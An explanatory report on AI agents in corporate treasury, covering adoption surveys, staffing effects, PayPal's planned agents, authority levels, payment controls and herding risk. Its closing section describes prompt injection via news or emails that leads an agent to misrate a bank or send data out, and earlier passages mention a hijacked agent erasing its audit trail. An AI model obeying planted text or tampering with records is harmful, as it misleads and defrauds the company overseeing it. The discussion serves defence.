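| Crisil Coalition Greenwich | Treasury staff at 142 large companies worldwide | February 2026 study | AI for account reconciliation, in use or planned within 12 months | Over half |
| PYMNTS Intelligence, benchmark survey | 60 CFOs of US firms with revenue of at least $1 billion | 15–19 December 2025 | Generative AI for capital management | 86.7% |
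| PYMNTS Intelligence, CAIO report | CFOs | Published December 2025 | AI to monitor working capital and cash flows | 45% |
| PYMNTS, article on PayPal | Finance teams | Published November 2026 | Generative AI for cash flow management | 16%, rising to 80% |

Much of the gap probably comes from the questions asking about different tasks. "Capital management" is broad enough to include a CFO asking a chatbot to summarise a loan agreement, whereas monitoring cash flows suggests software that does the job regularly. If the tasks and respondents had been the same, the 45% figure should have been the higher one, because "AI" includes "generative AI".

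Survey results also depend on who answers. A CFO speaks for the whole finance department and may count any team that has tried a tool, while a treasury employee knows whether someone still reconciles the accounts by hand. Crisil Coalition Greenwich surveyed companies worldwide, and the PYMNTS benchmark covered only large American ones.

The benchmark survey is also small. Its 86.7% is 52 of 60 CFOs, and with a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from 76% to 93%. The share had more than doubled since July 2025. The rise may be partly real, but it could also reflect differences between the CFOs who answered in July and those who answered in December.

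The rise from 16% to 80% is harder to trace. The 80% could be 48 people in a survey of 60, but no number of people out of 60 rounds to 16%, since nine would be 15% and ten would be 16.7%. Unless PYMNTS dropped the decimals, the 16% comes from a survey of a different size, and the two groups may not be comparable. PYMNTS's *What Enterprise CFOs Want From GenAI* also reports that 74% of enterprises use AI to support cash flow management.

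Most of these figures show only that a company uses AI somewhere. Every executive in PYMNTS Intelligence's *CFOs Push AI Forward but Keep a Hand on the Wheel* (2025) used an advanced form of AI for at least one finance task, but many hesitated to use it for work that needs judgement or involves several systems. The CFOs in the benchmark survey expected to take 6.3 years on average to embed generative AI fully in their companies, nearly double their earlier estimate. Citi Institute's *AI in Treasury* finds that most treasury teams struggle to get beyond experiments.

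Their older systems are one likely reason. Crisil Coalition Greenwich found that about 40% of treasury departments run on several largely unconnected enterprise resource planning systems (software that handles a company's accounts and orders), and that about one in five large companies still works with spreadsheets and manual processes. *The future of treasury in 2026* (Estrada, 2025) reports that 80% of the 246 treasury professionals TD Bank surveyed at a 2025 conference in Boston relied on "manual or fragmented" systems. That figure is higher, but it combines two problems that Crisil Coalition Greenwich counted separately, and TD Bank has an interest in the result because it sells treasury services.

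PayPal's treasury fixed these problems before it introduced its agent, but many companies may not follow that order. Fewer than a quarter of the large companies in the Crisil Coalition Greenwich study named better data quality as a top priority.

### Which tasks shrink and which grow

These tools mostly take over the work of collecting and moving information. QIRO replaces the manual monitoring of news, Centalion's agent copies data between systems, and Bank of America's dashboards spare an analyst from pulling payment data into a spreadsheet.

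Treasury staff will probably spend more of their day on checking and analysis. PwC expects finance staff to spend less time carrying out processes and more time supervising and improving agents. Jennifer Sanctis, who runs CashPro products at Bank of America, told Estrada that treasury staff are having to build skills that combine finance, technology and data. EY, which held roundtables with CFOs in December 2025, advises companies to hire more for analytics and digital skills. All three firms sell AI tools or advice on them, but they are probably right that the work is changing in this way, since somebody has to define "available cash" and notice when an agent gets it wrong.

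Whether staff will move to the promised "higher-value" work is less certain. Suppose an analyst spends five hours a day collecting data and three analysing it. An agent cuts the collecting to one hour but adds an hour of checking, which frees three hours. The manager could use those hours for more analysis, or could give the analyst the work of a colleague who resigns and not hire a replacement.

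Junior staff may also lose a form of training. An employee who puts together the cash position by hand every morning learns which subsidiaries can't send money abroad and which bank reports late. A person needs that knowledge to notice when an agent has counted customers' money as the company's own. Juniors who see only the finished total may become supervisors without having learned to recognize a wrong one.

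There is little evidence so far that treasury AI erodes staff skills. In a Wharton survey reported by Estrada (2025), 43% of business leaders warned of "skill atrophy" from generative AI, but the survey wasn't specific to treasury and recorded concern rather than actual skill loss. Some of the old manual work, such as repeatedly copying balances into a spreadsheet, also taught staff little. A treasury could keep the useful part by having juniors work out one entity's cash position by hand each week and compare it with the agent's, which would also test the agent.

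### Agents as an answer to a shortage of staff

Some people in the industry worry more about a shortage of treasury workers than a surplus. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Could Fill Treasury's Looming Talent Gap* (2026), Katherine Weislogel of Fifth Third Bank argues that AI agents are becoming a practical solution to this growing problem. If a treasury can fill only eight of its ten posts, an agent that does the work of two people doesn't put anyone out of a job.

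Using agents for routine work may leave companies short of experienced treasurers. Suppose one experienced treasurer leaves a department every year and a junior takes five years to train. The department needs five juniors at different stages of training to replace everyone who leaves. If agents take over the routine work and the department keeps only two juniors, it can replace two of the five people who leave over five years and has to hire the other three from outside. One company can do that, but if most companies cut their junior posts, there will be fewer experienced people to hire.

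This problem would appear only after several years, and by then better agents might also do much of the experienced staff's work. A treasury that relies on this risks having its senior people retire before the agents have improved enough.

### Whether AI is reducing headcount

According to Buchholz, Can Balcioglu tells his team at PayPal that AI is a productivity multiplier and not a threat, and that their hands-on experience with it is a professional advantage. The claim about experience is easy to accept, given the skills other companies now want. But higher productivity alone doesn't protect jobs. If 20 people become 25% more productive, they can do 25% more work, or 16 of them can do the same work as before.

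Balcioglu also has a practical reason to reassure the team. In 2025, PayPal's treasury asked its staff which of their processes AI could improve, and people who expected to lose their jobs would have been less willing to answer. The reassurance may well be sincere, but PayPal has published no figures on AI's effect on its treasury headcount.

The evidence from other companies mostly suggests that the same number of people are doing more work. Sanctis said that Bank of America is "not necessarily seeing companies restructure their teams", though the bank sells treasury software and so has a reason to play down job losses. The CFOs in PYMNTS Intelligence's *What Happens When CFOs Get Serious About Gen AI* (2026) had become less likely to judge the technology by cuts in headcount, but they could still be cutting jobs.

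OpenAI's contract team is a clearer case, because its output rose fivefold while its size stayed the same. But OpenAI was growing very fast, and a company with a steady number of contracts could have used the same improvement to shrink the team by up to four-fifths.

Microsoft's figures for collecting customers' payments allow a rough estimate of both effects. Over several years, annual collections grew from $200 billion to more than $350 billion, while the cost per dollar collected fell by 33%. Total cost therefore rose by about 17%:

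1.75 × 0.67 ≈ 1.17

If the cost per dollar had stayed the same, the total cost would have risen by 75%. Microsoft seems to have avoided a lot of hiring without shrinking the operation, although staff are only part of the cost and AI explains only part of the savings.

Large payroll savings are probably still rare. Almost every firm now has AI, but relatively few can show that it has made them financially better off, according to PYMNTS's *Finance Teams Embrace AI but Many Still Struggle to Unlock Working Capital* (2026). A company that had cut a fifth of its finance staff could easily show a saving. The McKinsey Global Institute estimates that today's agents and robots could technically perform about 57% of US work hours, but the institute also expects some jobs to grow or change, so the estimate is not a forecast of layoffs.

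None of these figures counts treasury jobs, and a department can shrink without an announcement. If a team of 20 loses 10% of its staff each year and doesn't replace them, it has about 16 people left after two years. Nobody has lost a job to AI, but there are four fewer openings for people starting a career in treasury.

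## The next agents: checking counterparties and opening bank accounts

As of 1 July 2026, PayPal's treasury was building two more AI agents. The first assesses the banks and trading partners PayPal deals with. Buchholz described it as "nearly completed", so it may well be in use by now. The second, which will run the opening and closing of bank accounts, was still in design. It goes further than any published use of the treasury conversational agent, because it will carry out steps in a process as well as report on it.

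### The counterparty agent

A counterparty is the other side of a financial arrangement, such as a bank that holds a company's deposits or a dealer that has sold it a currency contract. Counterparty risk is the risk that a counterparty fails to pay what it owes. PayPal has a lot of this risk because it keeps part of its own money and its customers' funds in bank deposits, commercial paper and corporate bonds. The agent will help staff assess each counterparty's creditworthiness, monitor changes and find where too much money depends on a single counterparty.

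Concentrations of risk are easy to miss. For example, a company's cash team might keep $300 million with a bank's German subsidiary, while its investment team holds $150 million of commercial paper from the bank's American parent and its currency team has contracts on which the London branch owes $50 million. Each team is within its own limit, and a list sorted by legal name would show three moderate sums, but the company has $500 million at risk with one banking group.

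To add them up, the agent has to link the three names to the same banking group. A language model could infer this from the names, but unrelated banks can have similar names, and a subsidiary's name may look nothing like its parent's. Looking up the ownership in a maintained list would be safer, much as a semantic layer supplies the definition of "available cash" so that the model doesn't have to infer it.

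The way the agent measures risk matters too. A common measure is the expected loss, which multiplies the exposure by the chance of failure and the share of the money that the company would lose. If the bank has a 0.2% chance of failing in a year and the company would lose 60% of its money, the expected loss is:

$500m × 0.002 × 0.6 = $0.6m

Splitting the money equally between five equally safe banks leaves the expected loss at $0.6 million, but the failure of one bank would cost $60 million instead of $300 million. The chance that at least one bank fails rises to about 1% if the failures are independent. An agent that reported only expected losses would not show this tradeoff.

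This agent will be harder for PayPal to test than the conversational agent. An employee can check a balance against a bank statement, but has no similar record for checking whether a bank was correctly rated "low risk". Bank failures are too rare to show whether the ratings are accurate. If a company uses 100 banks and each has a 0.2% chance of failing in a given year, it would see one failure every five years on average. It could test the agent on past bank failures, but the language model's training data probably includes those failures, so its ratings may reflect knowledge of which banks failed.

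### Opening a bank account, step by step

PayPal's cash management and treasury technology teams are designing the bank account agent together. It will coordinate account openings across the company's internal messaging and ticketing systems and show the person who requested an account how far along the request is.

PayPal hasn't published the steps. The table is an illustration, in which an invented company's new Polish subsidiary needs an account in złoty.

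| Step | What an agent could do | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Ask for missing details and look for an existing account that would serve | Explain why the subsidiary needs the account |
| Approval | Send the request to the right managers and remind them | Approve or refuse it |
| Bank forms | Fill in the forms and attach the company's documents | Check and sign them |
| Signatories | Draft the list of people who may approve payments | Decide who is on the list and up to what amount |
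| Account details | Copy the new account number into a draft record | Confirm the number with a known contact at the bank |
| Entry in the TMS | Complete the record, request the balance feed and close the ticket | Approve the record, including whose money the account holds |

The choice of signatories needs the most care, because these people will control the money. Confirming the account number also needs care, because a fraudster could send a letter that appears to come from the bank but gives the fraudster's own account number. An agent would copy that number accurately, and the treasury might then send the subsidiary's first €5 million to the fraudster.

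A mistake in the last step could spread to other agents. If the TMS record lists the wrong owner, the treasury conversational agent may count customers' money as available cash.

To close an account, someone has to find out which customers still pay into it, redirect those payments, move the remaining balance, cancel the signatories' rights and get the bank's confirmation. An agent could track these steps, but if it reported the account as closed when the bank had only received the request, staff might stop watching an account that could still send money.

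The status reports may be more useful than they sound. A company that opens or closes 100 accounts a year, and needs six weeks for each, has about 12 requests in progress at any time (100 × 6/52). Each may be waiting for a different person, and an agent can find the manager who has left a form unsigned for ten days. But it can't do much to speed up the bank. If the bank's own checks take four of the six weeks, even instant work inside the company would shorten the process by only a third.

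Buchholz mentions only PayPal's internal systems, so the agent may not send anything to banks itself. In that case, it would mostly pass work between employees, which is much less risky than submitting forms or changing signatories.

### Four levels of authority

The same language model can need very different supervision depending on what a company lets it do. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Henry Han (2026) distinguishes four levels of authority: assist, recommend, act with approval and act autonomously. In lending, an agent at the lowest level retrieves an applicant's credit data, while one at the highest level approves or denies the loan.

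Han's examples come from areas such as lending and trading, but the levels also suit PayPal's three agents. The last column applies Han's argument to a treasury.

| Level | Treasury example | PayPal's agent | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | Report how much cash is at a bank | Treasury conversational agent | The question, the query and the age of the data |
| Recommend | Suggest halving the deposits there | Counterparty agent, if it gives advice | Also the sources, the reasons and the treasurer's decision |
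| Act with approval | Submit account forms after a manager agrees | Bank account agent, most likely | Also who approved what, and every action that followed |
| Act autonomously | Move the deposits without asking | None of the three | Also the limits in force, and the model, data and settings behind the decision |

An agent can work at more than one level. The bank account agent could reasonably send reminders by itself but need approval for forms. If the counterparty agent only gathers ratings and adds up exposures, it belongs at the first level.

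The records have to grow because the company must be able to account for the decision later. When an agent only reports a balance, the treasurer who acts on it can explain the decision. When the agent acts alone, the explanation has to come from whatever the company has stored. Han calls any shortfall the "Verifiability Gap":

gap = evidence required − evidence available (or zero, if the company has enough)

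Greater authority raises the first quantity, and lost or outdated records lower the second. Han describes an experiment with credit data in which a routine model update moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lender's threshold. An auditor with only the new model could no longer reproduce the original refusal.

A treasury could have the same problem. If an agent moves $50 million out of a bank in March, an auditor might ask in September why it did. By then the AI company may have updated the model, and the bank's credit rating may have changed. Running the agent again might give a different answer, which wouldn't show whether the March decision was reasonable. Asking the AI company to keep the old version available helps, but Han points out that this doesn't preserve everything around the model.

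Longer logs don't necessarily solve this. Han's score for an explanation is the share of important steps that the company recorded, multiplied by how faithfully the records reflect the real process. If a log covers 90% of the important steps but its faithfulness is 0.5, the score is 0.45. If the agent's stated reasons have nothing to do with how it reached the decision, the score is zero however long the log is.

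Han offers companies three ways to close the gap. They can give the agent less authority, keep better records of how it reached its decisions, or store the exact model, data and settings so they can rerun the decision later. The first is often the cheapest for a treasury, since a manager's approval takes a few minutes and an archive of old models could be expensive.

The formula is useful for thinking about the problem, but a treasury would struggle to put numbers into it. It also sets a standard that people can't meet, because nobody can rerun a treasurer's past decision either. For an ordinary payment, an auditor mainly needs to see that someone authorised it and that the amount and recipient were right. Reconstructing the reasoning matters more for judgements, such as whether to stop using a bank.

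US bank regulators haven't settled the matter. According to Han, their revised guidance on model risk doesn't cover generative or agentic AI.

### Separate duties, limits and audit trails

Treasuries already limit what any one employee can do with the company's money, and they can apply the same controls to an agent.

The most basic control is to have one person request a payment and another approve it. A thief then needs an accomplice, and two people have to miss a typing error before it goes through. If 2% of requests contain an error and the approver catches 90% of those errors, two in every 1,000 payments go through wrong. If the approver reads only the agent's summary and catches half, ten do.

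An agent that both prepares and approves a payment removes this protection. Having a second agent approve the payment may restore little of it, particularly if both agents run on the same model and read the same faulty record. The approver should be a person who can check the original invoice or bank letter. The agent also needs its own login. If it uses an employee's account, the records will show that the employee did the work.

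Payment limits reduce the damage when the other checks fail, but a limit on each payment isn't enough. With a cap of $1 million per payment, an agent could send 50 payments of $900,000, or $45 million. A daily limit of $5 million would stop it after five payments. A treasury can also restrict the agent to a list of approved recipients, but this only works if the agent can't add names to the list.

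An audit trail records who requested, approved and sent each payment, and when. For an agent, it should also include the data the agent used and the rule that allowed the payment. The agent must not be able to edit the trail, since a faulty or hijacked agent could otherwise erase the evidence.

These controls take time. PayPal's treasury sends roughly 3,000 wires a month, so if people had to approve the largest 10%, they would review about 14 every working day, which seems manageable. If they had to review all 3,000, they would face more than 140 a day and would probably start approving wires without reading them.

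### Fixed rules between the agent and the money

Payment systems have to be predictable, but a language model can respond differently to the same request. Once a payment is legally final, the sender may be unable to get it back. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that gives their own views, propose keeping language models separate from payment systems.

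Their framework has three layers. In the first, an agent works out what to do and proposes a payment. In the second, software with fixed rules accepts or rejects the proposal. In the third, the payment system carries out accepted instructions without changing them.

For example, an agent might notice that a British subsidiary is £2 million short and propose a transfer of £2.5 million from another subsidiary. The rules would then check that the money is corporate cash, that the receiving account is on the approved list, and that a manager has approved any amount over £1 million. If any check failed, the proposal would go back to the agent. The agent could propose any transfer in the first layer, but it couldn't override the rules in the second.

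This is a good design for a treasury, and it makes Han's problem easier. The company may not be able to reconstruct why the agent proposed £2.5 million, but it can show exactly which rules the payment passed. But the rules still depend on good data, so if the TMS wrongly labels customer funds as corporate cash, the transfer will pass the first check. The rules would also let through a needless payment to an approved recipient.

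Using agents also raises a legal difficulty, because under most payment rules, each payment should trace back to an instruction from the account holder or someone who legally acts for the holder. But a company might tell an agent to "keep every account above £1 million", and the agent might make 40 transfers a week that nobody individually requested. Davidovic and Tourpe suggest digitally signed mandates that would state who the agent is, what it may do and up to what limit. They acknowledge that it is still unclear who would be liable if an agent went wrong.

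Davidovic and Tourpe also want people to approve high-value or high-risk payments, and they want "kill switches" that can stop an agent before a payment becomes final. But waiting for approval can leave another account short or make a hedge less effective, and an attacker who gained control of a kill switch could block legitimate payments. They therefore prefer restricting an agent gradually to shutting it down completely. A treasury might first lower the agent's limit, then block new recipients, and only then stop all its payments.

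Faster payment methods leave less time to use such a switch. In PayPal's 2025 stablecoin pilot, a dividend from Singapore to the United States that would usually have taken several days cleared in hours. The treasury benefits from that speed when a payment is correct, but it would have less time to notice a wrong one.

Davidovic and Tourpe are somewhat too optimistic about what agents can already do. They cite Bank for International Settlements findings that generative AI can keep cash reserves and prioritise urgent payments without special training. The findings appear to come from Aldasoro and Desai's experiments, which used only short, simplified problems.

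### What happens if many agents act alike

Even if every company controls its own agent well, the agents could together harm the financial system. The Bundesbank's *Agentic Payments* (2026), an article that Germany's central bank published on 21 September, warns that similar agents may behave like a herd and increase risks to the system. It also lists wrong decisions, manipulation, cyberattacks and unclear liability as risks.

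The Bundesbank also expects such agents to lower costs and speed up payments. Andersen (2026), in *Tysk centralbank*, reports that it sees uses for larger companies as well as banks, including planning payments and managing liquidity. The Bundesbank notes that agent-run payments still have a small market share, so the warning is about a possible future.

PYMNTS's *What Happens When 10,000 Treasury Agents Make the Same Decision?* (2026) applies the warning to company treasuries, whose agents might all move cash, buy hedges or reduce their exposure to a counterparty at once. If 1,000 companies each keep $20 million at the same bank, and their agents all react to a worrying news report by withdrawing the money within an hour, the bank has to find $20 billion. Each withdrawal is sensible for the company making it, but together they could bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived.

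Agents could also cause problems by waiting. If company A owes B $10 million, B owes C the same amount and C owes A the same amount, any one of them could start a chain of payments that clears all three debts and leaves each company with the cash it started with. But if each company's agent waits to be paid before paying, nobody pays. The caution of Aldasoro and Desai's model was reasonable for one bank, but payments could stop if every bank were equally cautious.

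The herding would probably be less extreme than this, because companies have different bills to pay. Human treasurers can also panic together. The type of AI matters too. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulated two kinds. Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from rewards, coordinated closely but were prone to something like a bank run. Large language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict.

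This weakens the herding argument for agents like PayPal's, if they run on language models. It doesn't make such agents safe to run unsupervised, because a treasury also needs to know what its agent will do. And a simulation can't show how thousands of real companies would behave if they bought similar tools that use the same news.

PYMNTS concludes that finance chiefs will need limits, escalation triggers and human checkpoints. These would slow the agents down, which helps when the danger is that everyone withdraws money within an hour. But a company's own limits can't fully prevent a run, since a $20 million withdrawal may be well within them. Only the bank, or a regulator that can see many companies' payments, would notice the total withdrawals in time.

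### Which concerns apply to a tool that only answers questions

The objections about irreversible payments and unclear mandates don't apply to the treasury conversational agent as long as it has read-only access. Any payment an employee makes after reading one of its answers is still subject to the usual approvals and limits.

The concern about herding applies only indirectly. If treasurers at many companies ask similar tools about the same bank and get the same alarming answer, they may all withdraw their money. The withdrawals would probably take place over hours or days, because the treasurers have to read the answer and arrange the transfers. This concern applies more to the counterparty agent than to the conversational agent, because the counterparty agent's job is to judge whether a bank is safe.

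Even tools that can't move money can give wrong answers or be manipulated. Davidovic and Tourpe warn of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text an agent will read. An agent that reads only internal tables of balances is hard to attack this way. But if the counterparty agent reads news or emails, an attacker could plant text to make a weak bank look sound or to get the agent to send PayPal's data elsewhere.

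A thief who hijacked a treasury agent with read-only access could still get a list of accounts, their balances and the people who approve payments. The thief could then send the right employee a convincing payment request for an amount that wouldn't look unusual. PayPal can reduce this risk by giving the agent only the permissions of the employee using it and by blocking it from sending data outside the company.
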